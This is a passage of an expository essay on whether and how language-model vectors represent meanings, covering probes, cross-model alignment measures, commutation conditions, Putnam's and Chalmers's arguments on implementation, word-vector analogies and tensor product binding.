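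The reply shows that a constraint could work, but not which one does. Lewis preferred to restrict the referents. Most of the countless classes of things are miscellaneous, and only a few follow real similarities and differences in nature. He treated this as a matter of degree. The class of silver things is a better candidate than the class of metal things, which is better than the class of green things. An object made up of the coffee in his cup, a nearby sparrow, some ink and his left shoe is a poor candidate, though not the worst. On this view, the correct interpretation is the one that fits what we say and gives our words the best candidates overall. This view requires believing that nature itself divides classes into natural and arbitrary ones. Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls that belief "anti-nominalism" and resists it.

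### Resemblance runs both ways

Correspondence also has the wrong logical form for representation. In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that resemblance, unlike representation, is symmetric. A portrait of the Duke of Wellington resembles the Duke as much as he resembles it, but he does not represent the portrait. Everything also resembles itself perfectly, yet few things represent themselves. Even two nearly identical cars from the same assembly line are not pictures of each other.

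An isomorphism is symmetric. If (0.62, 0.78) corresponds to Tuesday, then Tuesday corresponds to (0.62, 0.78), but Tuesday does not represent a pair of numbers. A homomorphism that loses information has a direction, from the more detailed system to the less detailed one, but either system can be the representation. A street map has less detail than the city, while a model's states for "Tuesday" have extra detail because they vary from sentence to sentence in ways that have nothing to do with the day.

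Most philosophers who base representation on structure accept this and treat correspondence as one of several requirements. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, notes that an account based on correspondence alone would count any structure as a representation of almost anything. These philosophers usually also require exploitation, which means that the system uses the correspondence in a way that explains its success at a task. Even that may not be enough for mental representation. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, argues that plants also have internal structures that mirror the outside world and guide their behaviour.

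### Narrowing the field

Someone judging vectors could require natural relations, in place of Lewis's natural classes. Distance, direction and rotation would qualify, but a list of seven pairs would not. This requirement rules out the worst cases, but it is unclear which relations are natural for a language model. Ordinary distance is simple to us, yet Park and colleagues showed that the predictions of a model like Llama don't fully determine the distances between its output vectors. A better standard is probably whether the model's later layers could compute the relation. Many relations would still meet that standard, including an ordering along each of thousands of directions.

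It helps more to fix the relation before looking. If seven points are in random order around a centre, the chance that they follow the calendar in one direction or the other is 14 in 5,040, or 1 in 360. A match would then be good evidence that something other than luck is at work. But a researcher who tries 100 unrelated planes and reports the best one has a chance of

1 − (359/360)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.24

of finding at least one match by luck. With 1,000 planes the chance is about 94 percent. The layer and the plane, or a rule for choosing them, therefore have to be fixed in advance along with the relation.

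Restricting the class of maps matters too, because under mild assumptions unrestricted maps can align any neural network with any algorithm. How much the usual restriction to linear maps rules out depends on the number of items, and Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, give the exact condition. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the vectors and w₁, …, wₙ the targets we want to map them to. A linear map that sends every vᵢ to wᵢ exists if and only if, for all numbers a₁, …, aₙ,

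a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ = 0 implies a₁w₁ + … + aₙwₙ = 0.

For example, if the vector for "zebra" is the sum of those for "horse" and "stripes", the target for "zebra" has to be the sum of the other two targets. The condition fails when four vectors are the single numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their targets are (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2). The step from the first item to the second equals the step from the third to the fourth in both sets. But the fourth vector is four times the first, and (4, 2) is not four times (1, 1), so no linear map takes the vectors to their targets.

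A linear map from vectors to targets exists only if every weighted sum that equals zero for the vectors also equals zero for the targets. If the vectors are linearly independent, only the sum with all weights zero equals zero, so a linear map exists for any targets. Seven average states with 4,096 coordinates each are almost always linearly independent, so a linear map can arrange them in any of the 5,040 orders. For 100,000 states of the same length, at least 95,904 independent weighted sums equal zero, and the same sums must equal zero for the targets. A linear map to arbitrary targets will then almost never exist. A good linear fit is therefore impressive only when there are many more items than coordinates.

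When there are few items, the solution is to fit the map on some cases and test it on others. A map that only records a list of pairs will do no better than chance on new ones. The days of the week are poorly suited to this test, because if two days are held out, only two positions remain, and a random guess has a 50 percent chance of placing both correctly. New sentences about the same days are a better test, and domains with many items are better still.

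Success on unseen cases makes coincidence unlikely, but Williams points out that the vectors may correspond to one structure only because they correspond to another that resembles it. For instance, researchers found a modest but statistically significant match between the states that colour words produce in BERT, an early language model, and a standard chart of how similar colours look to people. The states may reflect the colours themselves, or they may reflect how people use colour words, which in turn reflects the colours. The same question arises for the circle of months. Karkada and colleagues derived it from counts of which words occur near each other, so it matches both the calendar and a table of word counts. Neither match is a coincidence, but the correspondence alone does not show which structure the vectors represent.

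### Probes that learn the labels themselves

In practice, the map is often a trained probe. If a probe correctly labels nouns and verbs, this may be because the vectors contain the distinction in a readable form, or because the probe has learned to recognise individual words and memorised a label for each.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang tested how much a probe can learn on its own. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word occurred. Because they invented the labels after the language model was trained, any success in predicting them had to come from the probe's own learning. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

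"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested two probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe and a small neural network both identified parts of speech with about 97 percent accuracy. When each distinct word was given a random label instead, the linear probe scored about 71 percent, so even it had memorised a good deal, and the neural network scored about 93 percent. Selectivity, the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the random labels, was therefore about 26 points for the linear probe and under 5 for the network. This made the network's 97 percent much weaker evidence about ELMo. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but considerably more selective on the second.

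Random labels expose memorisation of words, but a probe can also succeed by relying on a different property that tends to accompany the right one. *Probes and Validity*, an online guide to current practice, describes a control for probes of grammar that replaces the content words of a sentence with invented ones. A probe that was guessing the grammar from what would make sense then does much worse. The guide sorts findings into three grades:

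- A property is decodable if a probe can read it from the vectors better than a baseline can.
- It is selective if the probe also does better than on a matched control.
- It is causal if changing the vectors along the probe's direction changes the model's behaviour.

Only the third grade meets the standard of Baker and colleagues' Level 3.

### Agreement between models

Vectors can also correspond to the vectors of another model. If two models with different designs and training data arrive at the same structure, one possible explanation is that both learned it from the world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. Its evidence came from giving pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models.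 The vectors of the two kinds of model corresponded more closely as the language models improved.

One measure of agreement is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, list the k items with the closest vectors in each model, and calculate what fraction of the two lists is the same. If the picture of a dog and its caption share 3 of their 10 nearest neighbours, the overlap for that item is 0.3. Another measure, centred kernel alignment or CKA, uses all pairs of items. Each model yields a table K of the similarities between items, adjusted so that every row and column averages zero, and

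CKA = ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖).

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the denominator corrects for the overall size of each table. A score of 1 means the tables are the same except for scale.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that large models can score well on centered kernel alignment (CKA) by chance. For unrelated vectors with d coordinates and n items, the expected score grows roughly in proportion to d/n, so wider models get higher scores. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 30 layers each give 900 comparisons, and deeper models give more, which makes a high best score more likely by chance. Neighbour overlap, the share of k nearest neighbours that two models have in common, has a chance level of only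 k/(n − 1) regardless of width, or about 1 percent with 10 neighbours and 1,024 items.

To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which picture and repeated the comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. This gives a threshold τ that scores from shuffled data rarely exceed. The calibrated version of a score s is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, a score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

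They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between CKA scores and the language models' performance was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry or the distances between neighbours, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

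Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on the negative half of that conclusion in *From Plato to Aristotle*, where they show that the correction can itself remove or reverse a trend. The threshold for the best match depends on the layers with the highest chance scores, and as models grow, it can rise faster than the best score. For the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend kept its sign when they compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the models. They regard convergence of the overall geometry as an open question.

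Measures can also disagree about the same two models. If one model's distances are a stretched version of the other's, with their order unchanged, every item has the same neighbours in both, but CKA can be low. When a test compares each item's ten nearest neighbours, those neighbours are closer to the item in a larger collection, so the test is finer. This accounts for at least part of a sharp drop in overlap that an earlier study reported for larger collections. The claim that two models agree is therefore incomplete without a stated relation and scale, as is the claim that the vectors have the same structure as the meanings.

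Gideoni and colleagues doubt that vision and language models will ever converge fully, because pictures and captions contain different information. In one of their examples, two photographs had a similarity of 0.96 and their captions only 0.44. In another, the captions had a similarity of 0.97 and the photographs −0.06. They also collected images for 15,455 analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". The right answer was among the ten closest vectors more than 75 percent of the time in every text model, and less than 45 percent of the time in every vision model. Under their condition for linear maps, no exact linear map exists between two sets of vectors if analogies hold in one and fail in the other. Some of the gap reflects the choice of analogies, since it is hard to show in a photograph that Paris is the capital of France. The results are good evidence against full convergence,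 but they are compatible with a growing overlap in which items are neighbours in both kinds of model.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that even perfect agreement between two models would not establish what their states represent. Measures of alignment compare patterns of similarity, and a pattern of similarity doesn't explain why a state has one content rather than another, or determine when the state is in error. Landau and Keren base this argument on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem, which concerns states that several different things can cause. The evidence for convergence is therefore compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures.

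Two models that match do not thereby represent each other, just as Goodman's two cars do not, and their match does not show whether either represents anything else. Putnam's permutation also works on both models at once. If we reinterpret every weekday vector in both as standing for the following day, all the similarities and alignment scores stay the same. Shuffling the captions, as Gröger and colleagues did, can show that an agreement is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not show what the vectors represent. Landau and Keren suggest looking inside the models instead, at which components read a state and what that state contributes to success or failure at a task.

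## Operations on vectors must match relations among meanings

Nearest neighbours, linear fits and alignment scores all compare fixed patterns. A system that represents the days of the week usually also has to do something with them, such as work out which day comes after Tuesday. Its vectors could lie on a perfect circle in calendar order while its own operations take Tuesday to Friday. The commutation condition excludes this. It requires that for every vector v that stands for something in the represented domain,

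decode(F(v)) = T(decode(v)).

F is what the system does to the vector, T is the matching operation on meanings, and "decode" is the decoding map.

### Two routes around a square

Mathematicians draw the condition as a square, with vectors along the bottom and meanings along the top. The vector for Tuesday, (0.62, 0.78), is in the bottom left corner. The arrow along the bottom is F, a turn of one seventh of the circle, which leads to (−0.22, 0.97) in the bottom right corner. The arrows up the sides decode the vectors, the left one to Tuesday and the right one to Wednesday. The arrow along the top is T, "one day later", which leads from Tuesday to Wednesday. The square commutes if applying F and then decoding gives the same meaning as decoding and then applying T.

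Some operations take several inputs. Raggi, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Structure Transfer*, write the equation for a homomorphism with any number of them:

f(μ(a₁, …, aₙ)) = ν(f(a₁), …, f(aₙ)),

where μ and ν are the matching operations in the two systems. Their example is the link between geometry and tables of numbers. A quarter turn of the plane takes the point (3, 1) to (−1, 3). The matrix for that turn has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and multiplying it by the column (3, 1) also gives (−1, 3). Raggi and colleagues add that an encoding is only worth having if it preserves the structure in a convenient form. Matrices are convenient because computers multiply them easily.

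Sometimes no F can satisfy the condition, because the vectors lack the necessary information. Suppose the vector records only whether a day is a working day, so that Monday to Friday share (1, 0) and the weekend shares (0, 1). The day after Monday is a working day, but the day after Friday is not, so F would have to turn (1, 0) into (1, 0) in one case and (0, 1) in the other. No function can do both. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, states the general rule that a matching operation on the vectors exists if and only if things that share a vector before the change also share one after it. Remainders after division by seven meet this condition. The numbers 2, 9 and 16 share a remainder, and adding one to each gives 3, 10 and 17, which also share a remainder.

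A successful probe doesn't show that operations on vectors match relations among meanings. Sun gives an example in which the world contains two numbers, u and v, and a network keeps only u. A probe can read u perfectly. But if the two numbers swap places, the correct value of u becomes the old v, which the network has discarded, so no operation on its vector can match the swap.

Decoding constrains F in a similar way. Llama's states for "Tuesday" differ from sentence to sentence, and F has to map all of them to states that decode to Wednesday. If F maps some of them to states that decode to Thursday instead, no operation on days matches F.

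### Hoare's method for programs

Programmers face the same problem whenever a program stores one kind of thing as another. A program may need a set of numbers, which has no order and no repeats, while the computer's memory provides only lists. Hoare (1972), in *Proof of correctness of data representations*, set out a way to prove that such a program works. The programmer first supplies two things. The abstraction function is a decoding map from states of the memory to the abstract objects they stand for, so it takes the list [4, 7, 2] to the set {2, 4, 7}. The invariant is a condition that every legitimate state of the memory satisfies, for example that no number appears in the list twice. The proof then has three parts:

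1. The starting state satisfies the invariant.
2. Every operation that starts from a state satisfying the invariant ends in another such state.
3. Every operation satisfies the commutation condition on such states.

The program therefore gives the right result after any number of operations in any order, because each operation leaves the memory in a state from which the next is guaranteed to work. Hoare called the paper "my belated understanding and formalisation" of other people's work. He cites, among other work, Robin Milner's 1971 definition of when one program simulates another.

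The second part of the proof is easy to overlook. Suppose "insert" adds a number to the end of the list unless the number is already there, and "remove" deletes only the first copy it finds. Both operations preserve the invariant. A programmer then makes "insert" faster by leaving out the check for repeats.

| Operation | List afterwards | Decodes to | Correct set |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | [4, 7] | {4, 7} | {4, 7} |
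| insert 4 | [4, 7, 4] | {4, 7} | {4, 7} |
| remove 4 | [7, 4] | {4, 7} | {7} |

The new "insert" still satisfies the commutation condition, because a list with a repeated 4 decodes to the right set. But it breaks the invariant, so "remove" gives the wrong answer one step later, even though "remove" itself hasn't changed. Testing the two operations separately on legitimate lists would have revealed no fault in either.

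For vectors, the invariant specifies which ones are valid. If the valid vectors are the seven points on the circle, rotating by one seventh of a turn preserves the invariant, but averaging two different points doesn't. The average of Monday's and Thursday's vectors has length 0.22 rather than 1 and points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, so no single day is nearest to it. A claim about a model's weekday vectors must therefore include a limit on how far a vector can be from a valid point and still count as a day, and the model's operations must produce vectors within that limit.

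### Newell's law

Cognitive scientists reached the same equation by asking how a mind can predict what it has not yet seen. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called it the representation law in his book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). In the notation used here, with X for a situation in the world and T for a change to it, the law is

decode(F(encode(X))) = T(X).

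Someone who wonders whether a sofa will fit through a doorway can try to carry it through, or can measure the sofa and the doorway and compare the numbers. The law requires the comparison to give the same result as the attempt.

The equation contains F as well as the encoded situation, so the stored item alone cannot satisfy it. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird's *Symbolic architectures for cognition* (1989) therefore treats representing the external world as a function of the whole computational system, not of the symbols alone.

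Piantadosi (2020), in *The Computational Origin of Representation*, illustrates this with the bits in a computer. Someone who found the pattern 11010 in an alien machine could not tell what it meant without knowing how the machine's addition and negation treated it. Suppose that the machine adds in ordinary binary, and negates a number by flipping every bit and adding one. Four readings of the pattern then make different predictions:

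| Reading | 11010 | Adding one gives 11011 | Correct sum | Negating gives 00110 | Correct negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit is a minus sign | −10 | −11 | −9 | 6 | 10 |
| Ones' complement (flip every bit to negate) | −5 | −4 | −4 | 6 | 5 |
| Plain count | 26 | 27 | 27 | 6 | −26 |
| Two's complement (flip every bit and add one to negate) | −6 | −5 | −5 | 6 | 6 |

Addition excludes the first reading, and negation excludes the second and third. Only two's complement, which nearly all modern computers use, fits both operations.

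Getting one operation right on one item rules out very few encodings. Piantadosi's theory builds mental symbols out of two simple functions, S and K, where K takes two inputs and returns the first. To encode that spring follows winter, we can let winter be K, spring be S and "the next season" be (K S). Applying (K S) to winter then gives S, which is spring. But (K S) gives S whatever we apply it to, so the season after spring is spring again. It is harder to find an encoding that gets all four seasons right at once.

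### Dead reckoning

The psychologist Randy Gallistel applies the condition to animals. His *Learning and Representation* (2017) defines a representation as a "functioning homomorphism" between processes in the brain and some aspect of the world. The homomorphism functions if the animal uses it to guide how it acts in the world. Gallistel discusses the idea at greater length in a book with Adam King.

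The clearest case is dead reckoning, which an ant can use to head straight home after wandering in search of food. The ant's position relative to the nest is the sum of its movements since it left. Signals from its senses and muscles indicate each movement, and some process in its brain adds them up. If the ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, the running sum goes from (0, 0) to (30, 0) to (30, 40). The nest is then 50 metres away, in the direction opposite to (30, 40). Here T is a movement over the ground, and F adds the signal for that movement to the running sum. The square commutes if the sum after each movement still decodes to the ant's true position.

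T can also be no change. Gallistel points out that the memory holding the sum must not leak, because a sum that shrank with time would represent the ant as getting closer to home while it sat still. With a leak of 1 percent a minute, an hour's rest would reduce 50 metres to about 27, and the ant would start searching for its nest about 23 metres too early. The movements also have to be recorded in a stable frame of reference. Many animals take their direction from the sun, which moves across the sky, so an ant that treated the sun as fixed would measure each movement from a slightly different direction than the last. To avoid this, the brain has to learn the sun's direction at each time of day.

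Most neurobiologists favour associative theories over Gallistel's account of the brain. In these theories, experience rewires the brain so that behaviour fits the world better, but the brain does not compute a representation of the world. Gallistel accepts that nobody has yet identified a memory in the brain that could hold the running sum, but argues from behaviour that one must exist. The two sides disagree about whether brains satisfy the condition, but both could accept it as a description of what dead reckoning by calculation would require.

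### Which operation counts as F

How much the condition excludes depends on who chooses F and when. One example is the 5,040 ways of assigning days to the seven equally spaced points, with "one day later" as T.

- If F is a turn of one seventh, chosen in advance, only the 7 assignments that follow the calendar in that direction satisfy the condition.
- If F may be any turn that takes points to points, 42 assignments satisfy it. There are six such turns, from one seventh to six sevenths. Each visits all seven points before it returns to the start, because seven is a prime number, and each allows seven places for Monday. With a turn of three sevenths, for example, the days from Monday to Sunday go at points 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1 and 4.
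- If we may define F through the map itself, all 5,040 satisfy it. The recipe for F is to decode the vector, move one day forward and encode the result.

The third option makes the condition empty, because the equation then means only that the day after Tuesday is the day after Tuesday. Newman's objection to Russell relied on the same freedom, applied to relations instead of operations.

F therefore has to be the operation the system actually computes. Someone who claims that a language model's vectors represent the days has to name the part of the model that computes "one day later", such as a particular layer or group of attention heads, and the kind of prompt that triggers it. The condition then leaves at most seven assignments. Choosing among them requires a connection between the vectors and the actual days, in addition to the operation.

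The system's answers do not reveal F. *The Body of Evidence*, a review of research on how the brain handles word meanings, recounts an argument by the psychologist John Anderson, who broke the path from stimulus to response into three operations. E encodes the stimulus, T transforms the internal representation (so Anderson's T is what we have called F), and D decodes the result into a response. Behavioural data show only the stimulus and the response. To see why that is a problem, take any reversible scrambling g of the internal representations, and replace E with gE, T with gTg⁻¹ and D with Dg⁻¹. The full path is then

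(Dg⁻¹)(gTg⁻¹)(gE) = DTE,

so the scrambled system responds to every stimulus exactly as the original does. One model could answer "Wednesday" by rotating a circle, and another by looking up the next entry in a jumbled list. Telling them apart requires access to the vectors while the model is running.

### Programs in rocks and walls

Fixing F in this way may still seem to allow too much. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state comes next. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out Putnam's argument using the example of a rock between 12:00 and 12:07.

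1. The rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it.
2. Let s₁ be the collection of states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the collection for the second minute, and so on up to s₇.
3. Choose an automaton, for example one that alternates between states A and B and so runs through ABABABA.
4. Define a physical state a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and a physical state b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". Map a to A and b to B.

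The rock then goes through abababa, the same sequence of states as the automaton. If we map s₁ to Monday, s₂ to Tuesday and so on, the same rock goes through the days of the week in order. John Searle made a similar but less detailed claim in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it had the same structure as the program.

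In these cases F is what the object really does, so the previous section's requirement doesn't exclude them. Some critics object that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is not a natural state, much as Lewis preferred natural classes to miscellaneous ones. Chalmers sets this objection aside because it is hard to draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states.

Chalmers's reply concerns runs that did not happen. An automaton's rule covers every occasion on which it is in state A, however it got there, so a physical system that implements the automaton has to satisfy conditionals of the form "if it were in state a, it would go into state b". The rock fails in two ways. First, its sequence of states depended on the exact conditions between 12:00 and 12:07. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that the map does not cover. Second, the automaton may have states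 that did not come up. If its rule includes "C goes to D", something about the rock has to make it true that it would have gone from C to D, but Putnam's construction matches only a trace, the sequence of states from a single run, and doesn't assign a physical state to C.

Chalmers then shows that this reply does not rule out an object slightly more complex than a rock. The object contains a clock, which reliably runs through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Its state is [i, j] when the clock is at i and the dial is at j. With the dial at 1, the states [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on map to the states that the automaton goes through from its starting state. If some state P is left over, [1, 2] maps to P, and [2, 2], [3, 2] and so on map to the states that follow P. Further dial settings cover any remaining states in the same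 way. Every conditional then holds, including those for dial settings that nobody has used.

According to Chalmers, this happens because automata without inputs have almost no structure. Each state has only one successor, so the machine consists of a few chains that end in loops. The week with "one day later" as its only operation is such a machine, and any reliable clock will implement it. Implementing the week is harder if the operation takes an input, such as "k days later" with k from 0 to 6. The system must then give the right result for 49 combinations of day and input, and the same state has to lead to different days depending on k. An ordinary clock fails because it goes to the same next state whatever the input.

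Adding inputs to the automaton still lets trivial systems qualify. Suppose one machine answers 0 to every number, and another works out at length whether the number is prime and then answers 0 either way. If we give the first machine a dial and a complete record of its inputs, every sequence of inputs puts it in a different physical state, and we can map each of these states to whatever state the prime-testing machine would have reached. All the conditionals then hold, so the idle machine counts as testing for primes, although the calculation is done only in constructing the map. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive but thinks we have to accept it for automata whose states have no parts.

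Chalmers's solution is to require that a system's states have parts. In a combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of components that can vary independently, and the rule specifies how each component depends on the previous state's components and on the input. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. Very few physical systems have the pattern of dependencies that a complicated automaton of this kind requires. Someone judging a model's vectors can apply the same standard by requiring several interacting operations on items that vary independently, and a decoding map too simple to do the calculation itself.

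Some philosophers still disagree. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, relies on a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open physical system implements the trace of a given automaton on a given run. Chalmers would accept much of that, but they disagree about whether a trace is enough. Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin's argument that disconnecting an idle part could hardly change whether a system is conscious. Whatever its merits for consciousness, the argument is much less persuasive for representation, because if a rock matches the week only on the one run that someone has already decoded, nobody can use it to find out a day they don't know.

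Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation still allow one physical system to implement several complex automata at once. If so, requiring the match to hold across possible runs rules out a vast number of interpretations but does not always leave just one.

### Errors that build up

Real vectors seldom satisfy the equation exactly. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbours are 51.4 degrees apart, and a vector decodes correctly as long as it is within 25.7 degrees of the right point. Suppose that F turns the vector 2 degrees too far each time. After 12 steps the error is 24 degrees and the vector still decodes to the right day, but after 13 steps the error is 26 degrees and it decodes to the wrong one. The margin shrinks as the number of items grows. With twelve months on the circle, the same error per step would give a wrong answer at step 8, and with 24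 hours, at step 4.

Errors in random directions partly cancel. If each step adds 2 degrees of error in one direction or the other with equal probability, the typical error after n steps is 2√n degrees. It reaches the margin after about 165 steps, though an unlucky run fails much sooner.

An operation can also enlarge or reduce the errors it receives. Sun distinguishes three regimes, according to the largest factor L by which the true operation can stretch the difference between two states, measured in terms of what later processing can detect. A simple model shows what L does. If each step multiplies the existing error by L and adds 2 degrees, the error after n steps is

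2(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

For L = 1, the error grows steadily, as in the first example. For L = 0.9, the error never exceeds 20 degrees, so decoding never fails. For L = 1.1, the error passes the margin at step 9.

In the seven-day example, the system can keep errors from accumulating by resetting the vector to the nearest valid point after each turn. Every step then begins with no error, so an error of 2 degrees never grows to 4. Digital electronics relies on this when each component restores a slightly weak signal to a full 0 or 1. Resetting can't repair an error that has already passed the margin, and it hides the mistake by putting the vector exactly on the wrong day. Resetting also requires separate valid points. The ant's position can be anywhere, so its running sum has no nearest valid value, and the ant needs something outside the sum, such as a familiar landmark, to correct it.

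Sun measured chains of operations on the vectors of image-recognition networks. Chains of hue rotations stayed accurate as they grew longer, but for heat diffusion, which blurs an image, the score fell steadily from 0.760 to 0.481. By one geometric measure, an unfitted random rotation could match a true change of hue better than a fitted operation did, even though it ruined the network's later processing. A claim that the condition holds approximately should therefore state a tolerance, a number of steps and a measure of error that reflects the effect on the system's later processing.

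### King minus man plus woman

The best-known operation on word vectors met the condition only loosely, and the way it was scored made the match look closer than it was. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig took word vectors from an early neural language model and reported that if they started at "king" and moved by the difference between "woman" and "man", they arrived close to "queen". Here T is "the female counterpart of", F adds the vector for "woman" minus the vector for "man", and the decoding map picks the word with the most similar vector. Researchers soon used thousands of such analogies to evaluate word vectors.

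In the standard test, the decoding map cannot return any of the three words in the question. A toy example shows how much this helps. Suppose "man" is at (1, 1), "woman" at (1, 1.6), "king" at (5, 1), "queen" at (5, 3) and "apple" at (1, 4). The difference between "woman" and "man" is (0, 0.6), and adding it to "king" gives (5, 1.6). That point is 0.6 from "king" and 1.4 from "queen", so the nearest word is "king". Excluding the question's words changes the answer to "queen", which the test counts as correct. Subtracting the difference instead gives (5, 0.4), and the answer is still "queen", even though F has moved the vector in the wrong direction.

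The same thing happens with real vectors. In *Issues in Evaluating Semantic Spaces Using Word Analogies* (2016), Tal Linzen found that when the words in the question were allowed as answers, the nearest word was usually one of them. He also tried methods that leave out the relation, such as taking the nearest neighbour of "king", and methods that reverse it. In some categories these solved a good share of the analogies, so a high score there mainly reflects which words are neighbours. Excluding the question's words can also produce false findings. Malvina Nissim, Rik van Noord and Rob van der Goot point out in *Fair Is Better than Sensational* (2020) that a test of what "doctor" becomes when "man" changes to "woman" can't return "doctor" under this restriction, even if that is the closest word. Some striking examples of sexist word vectors came from such tests.

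A better test of F would estimate one difference vector from many pairs and apply it to new words, with no answers excluded. Park and colleagues came close by comparing each word pair with a direction estimated from the other pairs. In the classic analogy test, however, the researcher does the addition. Word2vec, which made these analogies famous, never subtracts "man" from "king" while learning its vectors, so even a perfect score would show only that addition could serve as F in a system that performed it.

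## Combining token vectors without losing which word plays which part

The meaning of a sentence depends on how its words are arranged as well as on which words it contains. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three words but describe different events. A method for combining word vectors therefore has to preserve binding, the record of which item fills which role.

### Wholes from parts

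According to the principle of compositionality, the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its parts and the way they fit together. The logician Richard Montague made this exact in *Universal Grammar* (1970). He treated the rules of syntax as operations that build larger expressions out of smaller ones, and required the interpretation m to be a homomorphism from expressions to meanings. For every syntactic rule F there has to be an operation G on meanings such that

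m(F(a, b)) = G(m(a), m(b)).

Suppose that "dog" refers to Rex and "man" to Sam, and that Rex has bitten Sam but nobody has bitten Rex. The rule that joins "bites" to its object corresponds to an operation that picks out everything that has bitten the object's referent, so "bites man" picks out Rex. The rule that adds a subject corresponds to an operation that checks whether the subject's referent is among the things picked out. Rex is, so "dog bites man" is true. "Bites dog" picks out nothing, so "man bites dog" is false.

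The condition implies that expressions with the same meaning are interchangeable. If "water" and "H2O" mean only the stuff they refer to, then "the hiker thinks this is water" and "the hiker thinks this is H2O" must mean the same, but a hiker who knows no chemistry may think only the first. Defenders of compositionality usually respond that expressions can differ in meaning even when they refer to the same thing. Idioms are another difficulty, since nobody can work out what "kick the bucket" means from the meanings of "kick" and "bucket". Defenders usually treat the idiom as a single item.

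Vectors satisfy the condition too easily. Different words almost never have identical vectors, so a table listing a result for every combination of words would count as G. As with the earlier maps and relations, someone has to fix G in advance or test it on new combinations.

### Why adding vectors fails

Addition is the simplest candidate for G. Let the vector for "dog" be (0.6, 0.8) and the vector for "man" be (1, 0). The verb contributes the same vector to "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", so we can leave it out. The sum is then (1.6, 0.8) for both sentences, because the order of addition doesn't matter.

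Adding a label for each role does not help. The agent is the one who acts and the patient is the one acted on, and

(dog + agent) + (man + patient) = (man + agent) + (dog + patient).

A model could instead have an unrelated vector for every combination of word and role, such as one for "dog as agent" and another for "dog as patient". McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, consider this unlikely because it requires so many vectors. With 50,000 words and 20 roles, the model would need a million, and learning the vector for "dog as agent" would not help it learn the one for "dog as patient".

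### Binding by multiplication

In 1987 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced tensor product binding, which multiplies the vector for each role by the vector for its filler, the item that occupies the role. For example, the agent role could be (1, 0) and the patient role (0, 1).

1. To bind "dog" to the agent role, multiply each number in the filler by each number in the role. The result is a matrix with the rows (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0).
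2. Bind "man" to the patient role in the same way. This gives the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0).
3. Add the two matrices. The sentence is now the matrix M with the rows (0.6, 1) and (0.8, 0).
4. To recover the agent, multiply M by the agent role. The result is (0.6, 0.8), which is "dog".

"Man bites dog" gives a different matrix, with rows (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8). Multiplying it by the agent role vector gives (1, 0), the vector for "man".

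The recovery is exact because the two roles are perpendicular. Now suppose that they overlap, so that their dot product is 0.2. We can keep the agent role at (1, 0) and change the patient role to (0.2, 0.98), which still has length one. The matrix for "dog bites man" then has the rows (0.8, 0.98) and (0.8, 0), and multiplying by the agent role gives

dog + 0.2 × man = (0.6, 0.8) + (0.2, 0) = (0.8, 0.8).

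The error is one fifth of the vector for "man", with a length of 0.2. The result is still much closer to "dog" than to "man", which is 0.82 away. But each additional role that overlaps with the agent role adds its own error. With ten other fillers, all perpendicular to each other, the error would have a length of 0.2 × √10, or about 0.63.

*Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) states the familiar condition that recovery is perfect if the roles are perpendicular.

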